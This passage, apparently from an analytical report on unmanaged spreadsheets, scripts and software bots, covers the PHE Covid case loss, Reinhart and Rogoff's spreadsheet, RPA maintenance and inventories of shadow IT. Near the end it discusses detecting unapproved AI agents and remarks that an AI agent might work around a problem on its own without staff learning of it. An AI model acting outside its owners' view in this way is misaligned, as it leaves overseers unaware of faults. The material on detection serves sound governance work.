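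Fetzer and Graeber then measured how much faster infections rose in the badly affected districts than in the others. They estimated that the failure led to between 126,836 and 185,188 extra infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 extra deaths by about the end of October. The lower figures would be 22.5% of all infections and 30.6% of all deaths in that period.

This comparison only works if the districts that lost the most cases were not already heading for a worse outbreak. Harding's letter gives some reason for concern, since it describes the missing cases as spread across the country in line with current levels of the virus. If so, districts with more virus lost more cases, and might have had more infections later anyway. But Fetzer and Graeber found no link between a district's losses and its earlier infection levels or trends, and the effect remained when they compared districts whose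 outbreaks had developed alike. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (2021), a Johns Hopkins review by public health researchers, found these checks largely convincing.

The size of the effect is harder to accept, and Fetzer and Graeber themselves warn against taking it at face value. The Johns Hopkins review puts their estimate at 25 extra infections per delayed case and says this may be too high, because each case had only about three contacts outside the household. Dividing the lowest total of extra infections by all 15,841 cases gives eight per case.

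Even eight would be hard to reach, on a rough calculation. Suppose one in ten of those three contacts was infected, and each infected person passed the virus to 1.3 others every six days. Over six weeks, the infected contacts of one delayed case would lead to about seven further infections. Prompt tracing could have prevented all seven only if it had reached every contact and they had all isolated completely. In September the government's scientific advisers thought the tracing system was having only a "marginal impact" on transmission, partly because people weren't isolating. In addition, about three-quarters of the missing cases were no more than three days late.

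The 2021 published version of the study, whose abstract appears with Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary*, expresses the result differently, associating proper tracing with 63% fewer later infections and 66% fewer deaths than followed from the missed cases. A later review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, still rates the British evidence on contact tracing as inconclusive. The failure very probably caused additional infections and some deaths, but the true numbers could be well below the published estimates.

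### Reinhart and Rogoff's average

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on public debt in 20 advanced economies since 1946. They reported that when debt exceeded 90% of national income, economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year. The paper became an argument for cutting public spending. In LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*, the economist Robert Pollin, a critic of the paper, lists George Osborne in Britain and Paul Ryan in the United States among the politicians who cited it.

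Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result and couldn't. Pollin, who taught him, at first assumed the mistake was Herndon's, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Herndon then asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet, and they sent it in April 2013. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) used the full data and found average growth of 2.2% instead of −0.1%.

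The best-known reason is a formula that averaged 15 rows instead of 20, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Of these, only Belgium had any high-debt years in the data Reinhart and Rogoff used, so restoring all five rows raises the average by just roughly 0.3 percentage points.

Most of the difference came from two choices unrelated to Excel. Reinhart and Rogoff excluded several years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when debt was high and growth was mostly good. They also averaged growth over each country's high-debt years, then averaged the countries. New Zealand had only one high-debt year left, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That year counted as much as Britain's 19 high-debt years, in which growth averaged 2.4%.

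Correcting the formula and restoring the excluded years brings the average to about 1.9%. Counting every year equally then raises it to 2.2%. With the corrections in that order, the excluded years explain well over half of the 2.3-point difference, but only because the weighting gave New Zealand's bad year so much influence. If Reinhart and Rogoff had counted every year equally from the start, the same exclusions would have lowered the result by only about 0.3 points.

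Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error at once but rejected the other criticisms. They said the early New Zealand data had not yet been in usable form, and denied choosing years to suit their argument. They defended weighting countries equally by arguing that a few countries with long periods of high debt would otherwise dominate the results. They pointed out that their critics had also found slower growth at high debt, 2.2% compared with 3.2% for countries with debt between 60% and 90% of national income.

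Equal weighting is generally reasonable, but it is hard to defend when one country is represented by a single year. Neither side's averages can show that debt slows growth, because slow growth also pushes up debt as a share of income. Correcting the spreadsheet formula would have changed the headline figure from slight shrinkage to almost no growth, which politicians could have used in much the same way.

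### A chemistry script that depended on the computer

Reinhart and Rogoff built their own spreadsheet, so they could at least have checked what they had meant to include, whereas chemists who used the Willoughby–Hoye scripts relied on someone else's assumptions. The scripts, which Patrick Willoughby wrote in Python and published with colleagues in 2014, help chemists identify a molecule by comparing its measured magnetic signals with those calculated for likely structures.

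A flexible molecule takes several shapes, each with its own signal. The script calculates an average that gives the most common shapes the most weight. Suppose shape A makes up 90% of the molecules and has a signal of 170, and shape B makes up 10% and has a signal of 180. The correct average is 171. If the script matches the weights to the wrong shapes, it gets 179.

The weights and signals came from separate sets of files, and the script paired them by their position in a list. It built the list with a Python function called glob, which returns files in whatever order the operating system supplies. The pairs were correct on computers that supplied the files in alphabetical order, but on others the script mixed up the files without warning.

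In 2019 a team that included Yuheng Luo, Rui Sun and Philip Williams ran the same calculation on four operating systems. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts may have affected hundreds of studies* reports that Windows 10 and macOS Mavericks gave the correct value of 173.2, while the newer macOS Mojave gave 172.7 and Ubuntu Linux gave 172.4. Mojave came out four years after the scripts, so a chemist could have updated a Mac and started getting different answers from an unchanged script.

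Luo and Sun corrected the script in August 2019, and Willoughby, Luo and Sun (2019) record the change in *nmr-data_compilation.py* as "Fix the output sorting issue". "Hundreds of studies" is a guess at how many might be affected, not a count of wrong results. ChemistryViews notes that papers seldom state which operating system their authors used, so readers usually can't tell whether a result was affected. A difference of less than one unit may not change which molecule a chemist identifies, though it could if two candidates were close.

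The script had an owner, since Willoughby was still working in chemistry and responded publicly when the error came out. But he couldn't practically test it on every computer where someone might run it, and its users had little reason to think they needed to test it themselves.

### Choices that later users never made

Date conversion, the row limit and the order of files were harmless to most of the people who first met them. An office worker who types "2 Sept" usually wants a date, and 65,536 rows is plenty for a budget. These features caused problems when people used the software for something else, or on a different machine, and got no error message. Reinhart and Rogoff's formula was an ordinary slip by comparison, although the politicians who quoted the result had no more chance of noticing it than a biologist has of noticing a software setting.

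Scientists often teach themselves to use spreadsheets, which makes such defaults easy to miss. *A Pilot Study Exploring Spreadsheet Risk in Scientific Research* (AlTarawneh and Thorne, 2017) surveyed 17 people at a neuroscience centre in Newcastle. None had certified spreadsheet training and more than two-thirds had taught themselves, yet over three-quarters rated their skills as intermediate or better. The sample is tiny, but people who teach themselves mostly learn the features they need, so they are unlikely to learn about a default that causes no visible problem.

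Staff can also hand over a spreadsheet without explaining the corrections it needs. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) analyses 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures, including one at the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race over 2,400 metres. Experienced staff knew that the spreadsheet of starting positions needed an informal correction. After they left, nobody made it, and the 2026 race was about 37 metres too short. The stakes were low, but this case shows more clearly than any of the corporate losses how a spreadsheet can stay in use after the people who understood it have left. At a children's hospital in Edinburgh, an error in a design spreadsheet for the ventilation went unnoticed for eight years. The finished building was judged unsafe to open and needed £16 million of further work.

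### What outsiders needed to see

Herndon could not explain the result from the published paper alone; he needed the working spreadsheet. The chemists could trace their strange results to a particular line because Willoughby had shared his code. Ziemann and colleagues could not screen files behind paywalls. By contrast, the public got a comparable view of JPMorgan's risk model only through a Senate investigation.

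PHE's failure was different because its own staff found it. Outsiders could see the dashboard but not the templates behind it, and the daily totals looked plausible even though thousands of cases were missing. Fetzer and Graeber later used the dashboard's records to work out which districts had lost cases.

Publication helps catch errors only if somebody checks the work, and few scientists get credit for checking other people's files. The chemistry script was public for five years before anyone reported the fault, and Reinhart and Rogoff's result stood for three. Some checks take almost no time. Sorting a column of gene names brings the converted ones to the top, and Ziemann and colleagues offered their screening program to journals in 2016. Five years later, Abeysooriya and colleagues wrote that journal editors still had no system to catch the errors before publication.

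## How software bots multiply, break and displace knowledge of the work

Staff have fewer chances to notice an error made by a bot than one in a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet usually does nothing until someone opens it, while a bot can run unattended every night, changing hundreds of customer records.

### One bot, step by step

Suppose the insurance company where the analyst worked receives 200 changes of address a week through a form on its website. A clerk opens each form, checks the customer's driving licence number against the policy system, and types in the new address. This takes her about ten hours a week, and her manager asks for a bot.

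A developer, who may be a colleague with a few days' training, records the clerk doing the task once. The recording captures each click and keystroke, and a way to find each field again, such as its internal name or its position on the screen. It covers only the form the clerk was working on, so the developer adds rules. If the licence numbers match, the bot enters the address. If they don't, or if the customer has two policies, it puts the form on a list for the clerk.

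The bot also needs to log in, so it gets its own user name and password, like an employee (Osmundsen, Iden and Bygstad, *Organizing Robotic Process Automation*, 2019). Every night it opens each form, reads the fields, types the address into the policy system, saves the record and looks for the confirmation message. In the morning the clerk deals with the exceptions.

Bots can produce many exceptions. KAS Bank, a Dutch bank that served institutional investors, wanted a bot to process 2,000 transactions a week, but in a trial 20% were exceptions. At that rate, staff would have had to sort out 400 a week. The usual cause was incomplete or incorrect data, such as letters in a field meant for numbers.

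Even a simple check can need many rules. *Robotic Process Automation from the Design-Capital Perspective* (Ruha, Rinta-Kahila and Penttinen, 2023) describes a bot that checked the contact details on a Finnish engineering company's invoices. It compared the property manager's name in the customer database with a public register and with the contact on the work order. But the work order gave an email address instead of a name, and names often varied slightly between records. The company preferred a low error rate to automating as much as possible, so a person looked at any invoice where the sources disagreed. Ruha worked at the company and configured the bot, so the account is unusually detailed, but it covers one bot over four months.

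### Stopping, or carrying on wrongly

Suppose the supplier of the policy system redesigns the address page and puts the phone number where the postcode used to be. The clerk would hardly notice. If the bot finds the postcode field by its internal name and the supplier has changed that name, the bot stops. But if it finds the field by pressing the tab key three times, it types the postcode into the phone number field. If the system accepts any text there, it may save the record and show the usual confirmation, and the bot goes on to the next customer.

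An expired password does less damage. The company makes all users change their passwords every 90 days, nobody changes the bot's, and one night it can't log in. Someone finds out the next morning if the bot sends an alert to a person who still works there. Otherwise the forms pile up until customers complain that their letters are going to the old address.

A new policy is harder to notice because nothing on the screen has to change. In *Is RPA Causing Process Knowledge Loss?* (Mirispelakotuwa, Syed and Wynn, 2023), an automation specialist describes a new security rule that required a driving licence's card number as well as the licence number. A clerk who read the memo would start asking for both numbers. The address bot would keep accepting the licence number alone until someone rewrote its rules, and its log would show no errors.

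Logs only help if someone keeps and reads them. *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), describes an RPA system that could log all its bots' activity centrally. Neither the department nor its contractor had realized that the system wasn't storing the logs. The department's technology office didn't know that at least two of its bots didn't work, or that another was doing real work in an environment meant for testing.

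The General Services Administration (GSA), which promotes RPA across the US government, had stricter written rules. They required monitoring with alerts for any bot that handled more data than it should, weekly log reviews by the employees who ran the bots, and an annual review of each bot. According to GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), the agency never developed the monitoring, never gave those employees access to the logs and didn't complete the annual reviews. Managers called many of the requirements unrealistic, and in February 2023, during the audit, GSA dropped all three.

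GSA replied that its other controls made it technically impossible for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed. It also said that bots could delete or overwrite data only if someone had programmed them to. But the address bot is designed to overwrite records, so that limit wouldn't stop it from entering the wrong data.

### Why bots multiply

The address bot is easy to approve because it saves ten hours a week, takes one developer a few weeks to build, and requires no changes to the policy system. A direct connection between the web form and the policy system would be more reliable but might cost as much as five bots. If six departments each need a bot to work around the missing connection, the company would have done better to build the connection. Each department considers only whether its own bot is worth the money, so none of them makes that comparison.

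Osmundsen and colleagues studied three Norwegian organizations. One, a regional bank, chose RPA because the investment was small and results seemed likely to come quickly. Its central IT department had failed to deliver the improvements the bank wanted. Another, an energy company, started with bots in late 2016 to "play and learn". It met its goal of having 50 in operation during 2017, and by May 2018 it had trained about 350 employees in the basics.

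The energy company estimated that its bots had automated 1,200 hours of work a month, an average of 24 hours per bot. Its goal for 2018 was to automate 200,000 hours. If that meant hours per year, reaching it would take almost 700 bots at the same average. Targets like these give people credit for building bots but not for maintaining the old ones. McKinsey's *To succeed with bots, humans need to play a bigger role* warns that teams trying to deploy as many bots as possible sometimes neglect maintenance.

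### How upkeep grows

Suppose each screen changes once a year in a way that breaks every bot using it, and each broken bot takes five hours to diagnose, repair and test. The table compares a company's first ten bots with the hundred it has a few years later, when it is automating longer tasks. The figures are invented.

| | Early on | A few years later |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 10 | 100 |
| Screens each bot uses | 4 | 6 |
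| Repairs a year | 40 | 600 |
| Hours of repair a year | 200 | 3,000 |

The number of bots has grown tenfold, but repairs have grown fifteenfold, from 40 a year to 600. A developer can fit 40 repairs a year in between other jobs, since that is less than one a week. At 600 a year, there are more than two repairs every working day, which would keep nearly two people busy full time.

The bots may still be worth having. If each saves 100 hours a year, all hundred save 10,000 hours and need 3,000 hours of repairs. But companies tend to automate the most promising tasks first, so later bots often save less. A bot that uses six screens might save only 25 hours a year and need 30 hours of repairs. HUD developed four bots that it expected to save less than 30 hours a year each.

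Repairs also come in clusters. If the hundred bots share 30 screens, and an average of 20 bots use each one, a single redesign can break all 20 at once. Developers can reduce the work by having all the bots share one version of common steps, such as logging in. They then need to repair a shared step only once, though a mistake in it stops every bot.

Advance warning of changes helps too. One Dutch bank arranged for its software suppliers to give it two months' notice, but often couldn't get the same for external websites. Even inside an organization, the people who run a system can only warn a bot's owner if they know about the bot. GSA OIG checked the security plans of 16 systems that bots used, and seven didn't mention bots.

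There is little good data on how much upkeep bots need. Ruha and colleagues conclude that their bot added complexity and maintenance work, but they studied only one new bot, which isn't enough to tell what happens with a hundred. McKinsey, a consultancy, warns that when a company has hundreds of bots and no clear rules for maintenance, the number of change requests and technical faults could halt all of them, but it did not measure this. The number of bots also keeps rising unless the company switches some off, which managers may hesitate to do when they don't know who depends on them.

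### Who owns a bot

The address bot could belong to the clerk's manager, who knows what the rules should be, or to the team that built the bot and can change its rules. McKinsey describes a dispute over ownership as inevitable. The automation team claims the bot because the team configures and maintains it, while the business unit claims it because it does the unit's work.

Osmundsen and colleagues interviewed 26 people at the bank, the energy company and a government centre that handles accounts and salaries for other agencies. All three kept RPA outside the IT department. The government centre wanted people who knew the work to build the bots, partly to make sure the bots complied with regulations. At the bank, the IT department argued that building bots was programming and that the people doing it lacked proper training. A member of the bank's RPA team said IT considered bots "a poor man's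 integration tool" and would have banned them if it could. That is the RPA team member's account of IT's view, and only one of the seven people interviewed at the bank was an IT manager.

IT staff are more likely than business staff to think about passwords, testing and next year's upgrade, but they may not know that an identity check has changed. *Managing Robotic Process Automation* (Kämäräinen, 2018) describes a technology company that split the work. Business units developed their own bots, and a central team in another country put them into operation and controlled them. A business unit can see that a rule is out of date, but only the central team can change the running bot. That team may never hear about the new rule, so the bot can easily end up without an owner.

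Three groups ran HUD's program in less than four years. It began in the finance office in 2018 and moved to the technology office in December 2020. When the official in charge left in April 2022, another part of the technology office took over the program. HUD had stopped funding its main RPA contract the month before, and its own staff couldn't properly maintain bots that stopped working or needed changes.

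A bot can also still need managing after it is retired. GSA had assigned 56 employees to run 24 bots that it later retired, and 55 of those employees kept their access beyond the 14 days its policy allowed. Almost ten months later, some could still open a retired bot that handled social security numbers and similar data.

### What staff forget

Before the bot took over, the clerk handled 200 changes of address a week and might have noticed that a customer who gave a relative's address was probably only staying there for the summer. Nobody wrote this down, because such cases came up a few times a year and she dealt with them. Now she sees only the forms that break one of the bot's rules.

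Mirispelakotuwa and colleagues reviewed 51 articles and interviewed seven automation specialists about what happens after a company automates a process. One specialist said that people forget how to do a process within six months to a year if they leave everything to the bot. Another went back to a department with questions and heard that nobody there had done the task for two years. Managers often move staff to other work once a bot has freed their time, so a team can lose its knowledge even if nobody leaves the company.

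Changes to the process make this worse. Developers update the bot, but staff never practise the new version, so even a clerk who remembers the old procedure perfectly may not know the current one. If the bot then fails for a week, she can't simply take over. She may also be unable to tell whether the bot's results are right.

One of the seven specialists disagreed, saying his company had documented its processes and would keep the knowledge even if its experts left. Another also relied on documents but thought they couldn't match hands-on experience. All seven worked on building or managing automation, and nobody tested whether staff could still do the work. The study is therefore good evidence that forgetting happens, but it can't show how fast or how often. A better test would be to have former clerks process 20 cases by hand after six, 12 and 24 months, and compare their errors with those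 of clerks who never stopped.

However, building bots forced KAS Bank to assemble knowledge that no single employee seems to have had. The bank had automated 20 processes with five bots by the time researchers visited. Many of its staff had only ever understood their own steps, and the developers struggled to piece together whole processes from what different teams told them.

The bank then worked to keep that knowledge. It put charts of the bots' work on office walls, appointed "process champions" to train colleagues, and reviewed the bots every two months. Some employees learned to improve processes and probably understood them better than before. Others found it discouraging to correct a bot's exceptions and looked for different work. These accounts come from interviews with 15 managers, designers and other specialists, so we know only second-hand how the clerks felt.

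### Failure rates and savings

Writers on RPA often repeat the claim that 30% to 50% of first projects fail. The figure usually traces back to *Get Ready for Robots*, a 2017 report by the consultancy EY. Academic papers such as *Theorising Robotic Process Automation as Socio-Technical Change* cite the report. The figure appears to be EY's impression of projects it had seen, not a survey result. EY sells advice on automation, and the report's subtitle was "Why Planning Makes the Difference Between Success and Disappointment".

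In the survey of 250 companies that Cascais Brás and colleagues cite, half of those that had adopted RPA, about 15 out of 30, earned a positive return within 18 months. This number is similar but measures something different. Some of the other adopters may have needed longer.

The evidence in favor of RPA is equally uneven. Osmundsen and colleagues cite a study of several companies in which first-year returns ranged from 30% to 200%, and another that found cost reductions of 25% to 40%. McKinsey says RPA could cut a process's costs by nearly 80%. Companies with disappointing bots are less likely to invite researchers in, and consultants have little reason to publicize disappointing results.

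Auditors can examine programs whose managers would not have volunteered them for study. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) reported 14 bots in use, saving 13,644 hours a year. When its inspector general asked the offices that were supposed to be using them, it found seven in use, saving about 1,015 hours. HUD's technology office had relied on estimates made before the bots existed and had never checked those estimates.

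One bot accounted for two-thirds of the time savings HUD claimed. It was supposed to save 9,100 hours a year by summarizing reports for financial audits, but it took about three years to develop, and by then staff had processed the transactions by hand. Another bot cost at least $489,885 and was meant to save 100 hours a year by emailing employees who were late with their security training. The inspector general thought HUD could have done this with its ordinary spreadsheet and email programs. At least nine more bots were never finished.

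GSA's program was much larger, with 119 active bots in December 2022. In its financial report for 2020, GSA said more than 70 bots freed over 240,000 hours of work a year. That is about 3,400 hours per bot, more than ten times the energy company's average. In 2023 GSA's inspector general found that the agency hadn't verified the hours with the people who used the bots, and called the figure inaccurate and unreliable. GSA also hadn't tracked what each bot cost. In *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026), the inspector general accepted that GSA had taken appropriate steps to fix both problems, but the review doesn't give a new estimate of the savings.

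Bots can still save time. The US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service built nearly 100 bots and reported that they had saved more than 65,000 hours. HUD's inspector general quoted that figure without testing it, but it is plausible for an agency with a lot of repetitive work. HUD's seven working bots did save some time, and a bot that does a stable task thousands of times a year can easily pay for itself. But organizations can't tell which bots pay for themselves by counting the bots they have built or adding up the savings they predicted.

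Some companies are now adding AI agents to their bots, according to Cascais Brás and colleagues. After a redesign, an agent might recognize the postcode field by its label and continue correctly where the address bot would have stopped. Someone would still have to tell it about the new identity check, and if it worked around a problem on its own, staff might never learn about the problem.

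## Why organizations cannot list their own automation

HUD reported 14 bots as in use, but half of them were not, even though a central program had developed them. Spreadsheets and scripts are harder to count, because there are far more of them and the people who build them seldom tell anyone. To make an inventory, someone has to decide what to include, find the candidates, work out what each one is for and who owns it, judge how much it matters, and keep the list up to date, and any of these steps can go wrong.

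### What to count and where to look

Five years after the insurance analyst built her workbook, there may be 60 monthly copies of it, plus the one her manager asked for and any that people have emailed each other. The company could reasonably count them as one item or as more than 60. A program that matches identical files would not group the monthly copies, because each holds a different month's figures and the later ones have her colleague's extra column. Listing only the newest copy is simpler, but the man in the other department may have linked his workbook to an older one.

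Checking every file soon becomes impractical. Spending five minutes on each of the more than 39,000 spreadsheet files in the two administrative units would take about 3,250 hours, or nearly two years' work for one person. A company can decide to list only business-critical files, but someone has to look at the files to find out which ones are critical. The bank Chambers and Hamill describe left that judgment to its managers, whose lists omitted several highly critical applications.

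Klotz and colleagues mention several ways to search, including scanning computers for installed software, going through help desk requests and surveying employees. A scan of installed software finds Excel and Python but not the macros and scripts people made with them, which have no installer. Help desk requests mostly reveal tools that have gone wrong. A search of the shared drives would find a script that copies invoices every night, but it would look much like one somebody wrote to rename photos and used once.

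Surveys depend on employees' memory and honesty, and someone who reports a home-made tool may have to document it or give it up. Klotz and colleagues describe staff who miss a project's deadline and continue the project unofficially to hide the delay. The people compiling the list may also have unsanctioned tools to hide. According to Cisco's *The Shadow IT Dilemma*, 83% of IT staff admit to using unsanctioned software or services. Klotz and colleagues suggest that employees may come forward if the IT department offers to support what they have built, which seems more promising than asking them to admit to it.

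### Purpose, owner and importance

Software can do part of the next step. Shubbak and Thorne (2016), in *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets*, describe an Excel add-in that builds an inventory and scores each file's risk. It counts the cells, formulas, macros and charts automatically. The user then fills in a short form, mostly tick boxes, about matters such as how many people use the file and whether it supports decisions. The add-in turns the answers into three percentage grades and takes a weighted average:

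risk = (15 × importance + 15 × complexity + 8 × use) / 38

The result depends heavily on how the user fills in the form. If a user wrongly says that a file doesn't support decisions, its score falls by about nine percentage points. The add-in estimates the money at stake from the largest amount in any cell formatted as currency, so a workbook that calculates default rates for a bank could get no points for money. The score also doesn't depend on whether anybody owns the file.

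The add-in leaves two kinds of spreadsheet out of the risk ranking. One is idle files, which makes sense given how many there are, but a workbook for the annual tax return can look idle for 11 months. The other is spreadsheets that only hold data, which Shubbak and Thorne suggest moving to a database. That would have been good advice for Public Health England's Covid-19 templates, but until somebody followed it, the templates would have been missing from the list of files to audit.

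A file's properties usually name the person who created it and the person who last saved it, but that isn't enough to identify an owner. For the analyst's workbook, these are a former employee and a colleague who presses a button once a month. The colleague might agree to become the owner, but he would be accepting blame for a total he can't check. If his manager appointed him anyway, the inventory would look complete, but he would understand the workbook no better than before.

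### Entries that go out of date

Suppose every entry in an inventory is correct when the company finishes it, and, as a hypothetical rate, 2% of the owners change jobs each month. If nobody updates the list, 78% of the names are still right after a year and 48% after three years. Even a lower rate would leave many wrong names if the spreadsheets stay in use for long enough. People also create new files and find new uses for old ones. They may complete an inventory because a regulator or auditor has set a deadline, but they have less reason to update it after the deadline passes.

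AI agents can make a list out of date much faster. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that an agent may exist only for the length of one task and that anyone who can call an AI service can create one. They argue that if a person has to register each agent first, employees will either skip the step or find it so slow that they run their agents elsewhere. They work for a company that sells controls for agents, and they give no measurements to support this argument.

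### Fifty-one cloud services or 730

Writers on shadow IT often repeat that chief information officers (CIOs) "vastly underestimate" it, a claim based on data from the network equipment company Cisco about its own customers. Canale and Soulis present the claim as a conclusion of the review of 107 studies by Klotz and colleagues, but the review mentions it only as background in its introduction. The review cites a CIO.com article about Cisco's research, also available as TechCentral.ie's *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015).

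Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma* reports on network traffic at large companies in the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia between January 2013 and July 2015. IT departments estimated that their companies used an average of 51 cloud services, meaning software or storage that another company runs over the internet, but Cisco counted 730. *The Shadow IT Dilemma* gives an estimate of 91 and a count of 1,220, although CIO Dive reports the count as about 1,120.

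Cisco was selling a service that found unapproved cloud services, and companies that bought the service may already have suspected a problem. Traffic also shows only that somebody connected to a service, which might have been one employee converting one file. CIO Dive quotes Forrester analyst Andras Cser, whose own estimates of shadow IT were closer to 30% to 40%. If he meant the share of services that IT didn't know about, Cisco's equivalent figure would be over 90%.

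Canale and Soulis cite a similar figure for AI, also from a seller. The security company Snyk found that its customers' security teams saw roughly a third of the AI in their organizations. Sellers have an interest in finding a large gap, so the exact ratios deserve little trust. It is easier to believe that organizations undercount, because Chambers and Hamill had no such product to sell and also found important applications missing. But nobody seems to have made a comparable count of spreadsheets and scripts, which are harder to see in network traffic than cloud services.

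### Estimating what two searches missed

A company can estimate what it has missed by searching twice in different ways. Biologists count fish in a lake like this, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a scan of shared drives finds 300 items in use, a survey of staff finds 200, and 60 appear in both. The scan therefore found 60 of the survey's 200 items, or 30%. If it also found 30% of everything else, its 300 items are 30% of the total:

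300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

The two searches together found 440 different items (300 + 200 − 60), so about 560 are still missing. Chance alone could easily move the estimate of the total by up to 200 either way.

The method assumes that the survey is equally likely to find an item whether or not the scan found it. That is doubtful, because a well-known workbook on a shared drive is easy for both to find, while a script on one person's laptop is hard for both. In the next table, which divides items into easy and hard groups, the scan finds half of the easy items and the survey finds a quarter, but each finds only a tenth of the hard ones.

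| | Easy to find | Hard to find | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that exist | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Found by the scan | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Found by the survey | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by both | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The company would see the same 300, 200 and 60 and again estimate 1,000 items, but there are really 1,400. The items that are easy to find make the two searches agree more, so the scan seems more thorough than it is. If there were another 500 items that neither search could ever find, the estimate would still be 1,000.

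The estimate can also be too high. If staff call a workbook "the regional sheet" but its file name is different, the company may not realize that both searches found it. If there were actually 80 matches rather than 60, the estimate falls to 750. The method is useless for two searches that look for different things, such as spreadsheets and bots, because their results will hardly overlap. For two broad searches with careful matching, though, 1,000 is better treated as a minimum.

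Mismatches between the searches may give clues to where the missing items are, which the estimate doesn't show. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that unmanaged agents are most likely to turn up where sources don't match. For example, a running program may hold a password or access key that appears in none of the company's code. They had written software to make such comparisons but had not yet built it into their running product.

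### Agents that behave like ordinary programs

Canale and Soulis argue that unapproved agents behave too much like other software to be identified by their behavior. An agent has to contact a language model and then act on the answer, so it typically keeps a connection to an online service open and runs commands on the computer, as does a program that installs software.

A "behavioural twin" is an ordinary program that behaves just like an agent. For example, suppose a script sends requests to an AI service and runs a command after each reply. If someone changes only the address, so that the script contacts a public software catalogue instead, it still starts the same programs and makes its connections at the same times. A detector that uses only this behavior must classify both versions the same way, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about its twin.

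Canale and Soulis therefore built Agent Detector, a free Windows program that also checks which service a program is contacting. Its lists contain 184 entries for AI services and 39 AI tools. A program that contacts a listed service and runs commands is probably an agent. The detector also looks at installed software, settings and records of past use. It is meant to run every hour and shows the user a notice instead of blocking anything.

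They tested Agent Detector on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents and nine benign workloads. The agents were scripts that contacted AI services, mostly real ones, and in most cases ran harmless commands. No model made any decisions. Three of the workloads were behavioral twins, five were ordinary programming tasks, and one was a script that had set off a false alarm in an earlier version. The table compares Agent Detector with three simpler methods, counting only what each flagged in at least three of five runs.

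| Method | Agents found (of 12) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI tools | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior of programs that run scripts | 9 | 4 |
| Behavior of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioral methods flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Canale and Soulis tested only simple rules, though, and acknowledge that finer details, such as the timing of a model's replies, might distinguish agents from their twins. The list of names matched nothing because home-made scripts aren't products, but it could still match the commercial tools on the same laptop.

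Agent Detector's perfect score of 12 out of 12 is limited evidence of how well it detects agents. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and with administrator rights it found 11 of the 12. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after earlier versions raised the false alarm and missed four of the agents, so those five cases were no longer a fair test. Even if real agents resembled the synthetic ones, the score would be compatible with a true detection rate of 74%.

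The timing was favorable too, because each scan ran within seconds of the agent starting. In a separate experiment, Canale and Soulis scanned 40 times, at irregular intervals, for an agent that worked on and off, and found it 15 times. If that rate held all day and each scan were independent, eight hourly scans would find the agent at least once about 98% of the time. But many scripts don't run all day, and the detector recognizes some AI services less reliably than the one the agent used in this experiment. It also missed three other agents that Canale and Soulis had included to test its known limits.

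The detector's own lists also go out of date. An earlier version reported a GitHub programming tool that wasn't installed, because another product had started using the same folder. Canale and Soulis write that product names and service addresses change monthly, so someone has to maintain the lists as carefully as those in antivirus software. They recommend a trial of several weeks on employees' computers to measure how often the program raises false alarms. In their model of how shadow IT grows, finding agents matters because nobody can deliberately retire an agent they don't know about.

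### What an entry leaves out

For one of the home-made agents, Agent Detector reported that python.exe was using an AI service and was probably a custom agent. Python.exe runs any Python script, so a manager reading the entry would learn roughly what kind of thing was running but not its purpose. The word "active" can also mislead, because on the same laptop the detector found background services from two AI products that run whether or not anyone is using them.

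A fuller entry can still leave a serious error undetected. The entry for the analyst's workbook might correctly give the file's location, purpose (combining regional sales) and owner, even though the workbook's total leaves out a region. Somebody would have to work through the formulas to find the error, which takes hours for one file and would take years for a thousand.

Dependents are harder still to list, because most of the evidence is outside the file. When the man in the other department linked his workbook to the analyst's, Excel stored the link in his file and recorded nothing in hers. Someone would have to search every other workbook in the company to find it. The finance team pastes the total into its monthly report as a plain number, so neither file contains a link. To learn of that dependent, the company would have to find the person who pastes the number and ask.

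## Why automation without an owner is kept running

Deleting the analyst's workbook would save the company almost nothing and might leave the finance team's monthly report without a figure. A manager who doesn't know who uses the workbook will find it easier to keep it, and the next manager will probably do the same.

### How automation loses its owner

Ownership usually lapses without anyone deciding that it should. When an employee leaves, the company takes back her laptop and closes her account, but a shared workbook or a script on a server can remain in use. A lapse is harder to notice after a reorganization, because the owner may still work in the same building. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most suitable owner of a piece of software at Facebook changed as the company reorganized and people took on new roles. Facebook had about 100,000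 scheduled data-processing jobs of one type, and the paper counts about 10,000 changes of owner among them in four months. Some of these changes came from a deliberate effort to put better-suited people in charge, so the count doesn't show how fast owners become outdated in an ordinary year, but it does suggest that many of the recorded owners had been the wrong people.

A file can also change hands without the reasoning behind it, as the Hobart Cup's spreadsheet did. A successor who finds an odd formula can't tell whether it is a correction or a mistake, and will probably leave it there.

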